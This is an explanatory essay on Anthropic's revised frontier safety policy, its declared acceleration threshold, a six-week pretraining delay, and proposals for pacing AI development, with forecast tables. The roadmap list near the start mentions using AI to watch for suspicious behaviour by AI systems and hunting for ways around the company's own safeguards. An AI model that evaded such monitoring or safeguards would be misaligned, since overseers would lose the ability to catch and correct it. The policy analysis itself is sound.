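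It is fair to say that Anthropic "weakened" its promise to pause and its commitments on future security, but it did not make the February change "quietly". It announced the change in a long post that included a list of what had not worked. The signers also disagree widely about what the company should do instead. Restoring the old promise couldn't satisfy them all, because they include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting to accelerate it.

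Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes has, sometimes hasn't, and sometimes had little choice.

### What changed after Anthropic crossed its line

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and that it was still "evaluating the implications". Under the 2025 policy, the same finding would have required it to have stronger safeguards in place or to pause, unless it used the exception for competitors. Under the current policy, it has to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans. Zinner sets out the main ones:

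- Anthropic will keep records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.
- It will do ambitious research on security.
- It will assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their inner workings.
- It will try to find more ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.
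- It will describe its progress in risk reports, which outsiders will review.

Anthropic had already published most of these goals in February, nine months before it met the threshold, so the finding made pursuing them a commitment but did not start the work. Anthropic still writes the goals, can revise them and grades its own progress. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry at this threshold, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

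On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because the company had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than it had at the time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

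Amodei did not mention the threshold when he explained the delay. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The run was due to start in the month when Anthropic declared the threshold met, so the two decisions may well be related. But the policy did not require the delay, and Anthropic has not connected the two.

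The delay still complicates the story about lapsed promises. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own. A month later it did so to a limited extent, though no promise required it to. Perhaps the leaders' intentions matter more than the policy's wording. Or perhaps the company could afford a six-week delay. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

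Outsiders also can't check how long the delay is, because they never saw the original schedule. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought that faking such a public pause would be reckless, since an employee would probably expose it. The independent evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could settle the question if the company lets them publish the answer.

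Even if the delay is exactly as described, it may not postpone the danger by much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he considers slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. If better algorithms make training six times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimated, a run that starts 42 days late can use methods that are about 23% more efficient (6^(42/365) ≈ 1.23) and so produce a better model.

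Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could set Anthropic back considerably relative to its rivals while barely delaying the arrival of dangerous AI.

### Plans without thresholds

If thresholds are hard to measure and enforce, developers could follow rules that apply whatever the tests show. The mildest such rule requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, without first having to declare that a threshold has been crossed. Williams and Freund value these reports because they explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead.

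The rules for these reports still depend on thresholds. The reports cover unreleased models only if Anthropic determines that they could add significant risk. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and the company thinks it has "significantly redacted" the report. Regular reports can also obscure a close call, as the public wording of the August report did.

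A waiting period would restrict what companies do. Amodei proposes that they wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. A fixed wait slows progress more as progress speeds up, without anyone having to measure the acceleration. If each generation normally takes *T* days and the company waits *W* days before using it to build the next, progress slows by a factor of up to

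1 + *W*/*T*.

With a 60-day wait, a company that needs 180 days per generation slows to three-quarters of its normal pace, and one that needs only 30 days slows to a third. These are upper limits on the slowdown, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates for what such rules would achieve:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
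|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that even a short wait would have more effect than delaying a single training run, provided companies repeated the wait with every model. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would have to decide which models qualify. If the cut-off were a gain of five points on an index, a company could improve its models four points at a time and never have to wait.

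Covering every model would remove that problem, but a regulator would still have to decide what counts as using a model to improve its successors. Amodei notes that companies have used AI for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. An inspector could check computer logs to see which model did which work. This is probably easier than measuring a model's capability, but it requires access to some of a company's most confidential records.

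Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors would have to tell research apart from other uses of the same chips, and someone would have to choose the cap. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. His plan for pacing therefore includes the kind of threshold that Anthropic found hard to apply.

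| Rule | What nobody has to measure | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Regular risk reports | Whether a model has crossed a line | How large the risk is, and when outsiders must review the report |
| Waiting period for every new model | Capability and the pace of progress | Which uses count as improving future models |
| Waiting period for much stronger models | The pace of progress | Whether a model is much stronger |
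| Cap on research computing | Capability | Which computing is research, and how much is safe |
| Immediate pause | Whether AI is dangerous yet | When it is safe to resume |

An immediate pause needs the least measurement to begin, but it needs a condition for ending. If no agreement with China is possible, the AI Futures Project would have development resume as slowly as it can without losing to China, which requires estimating China's progress. Otherwise, its overall aim is to prevent the most dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence" how to build it safely. Amodei would continue development, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. A regulator asked to enforce either position would first need to know what evidence would meet its condition.
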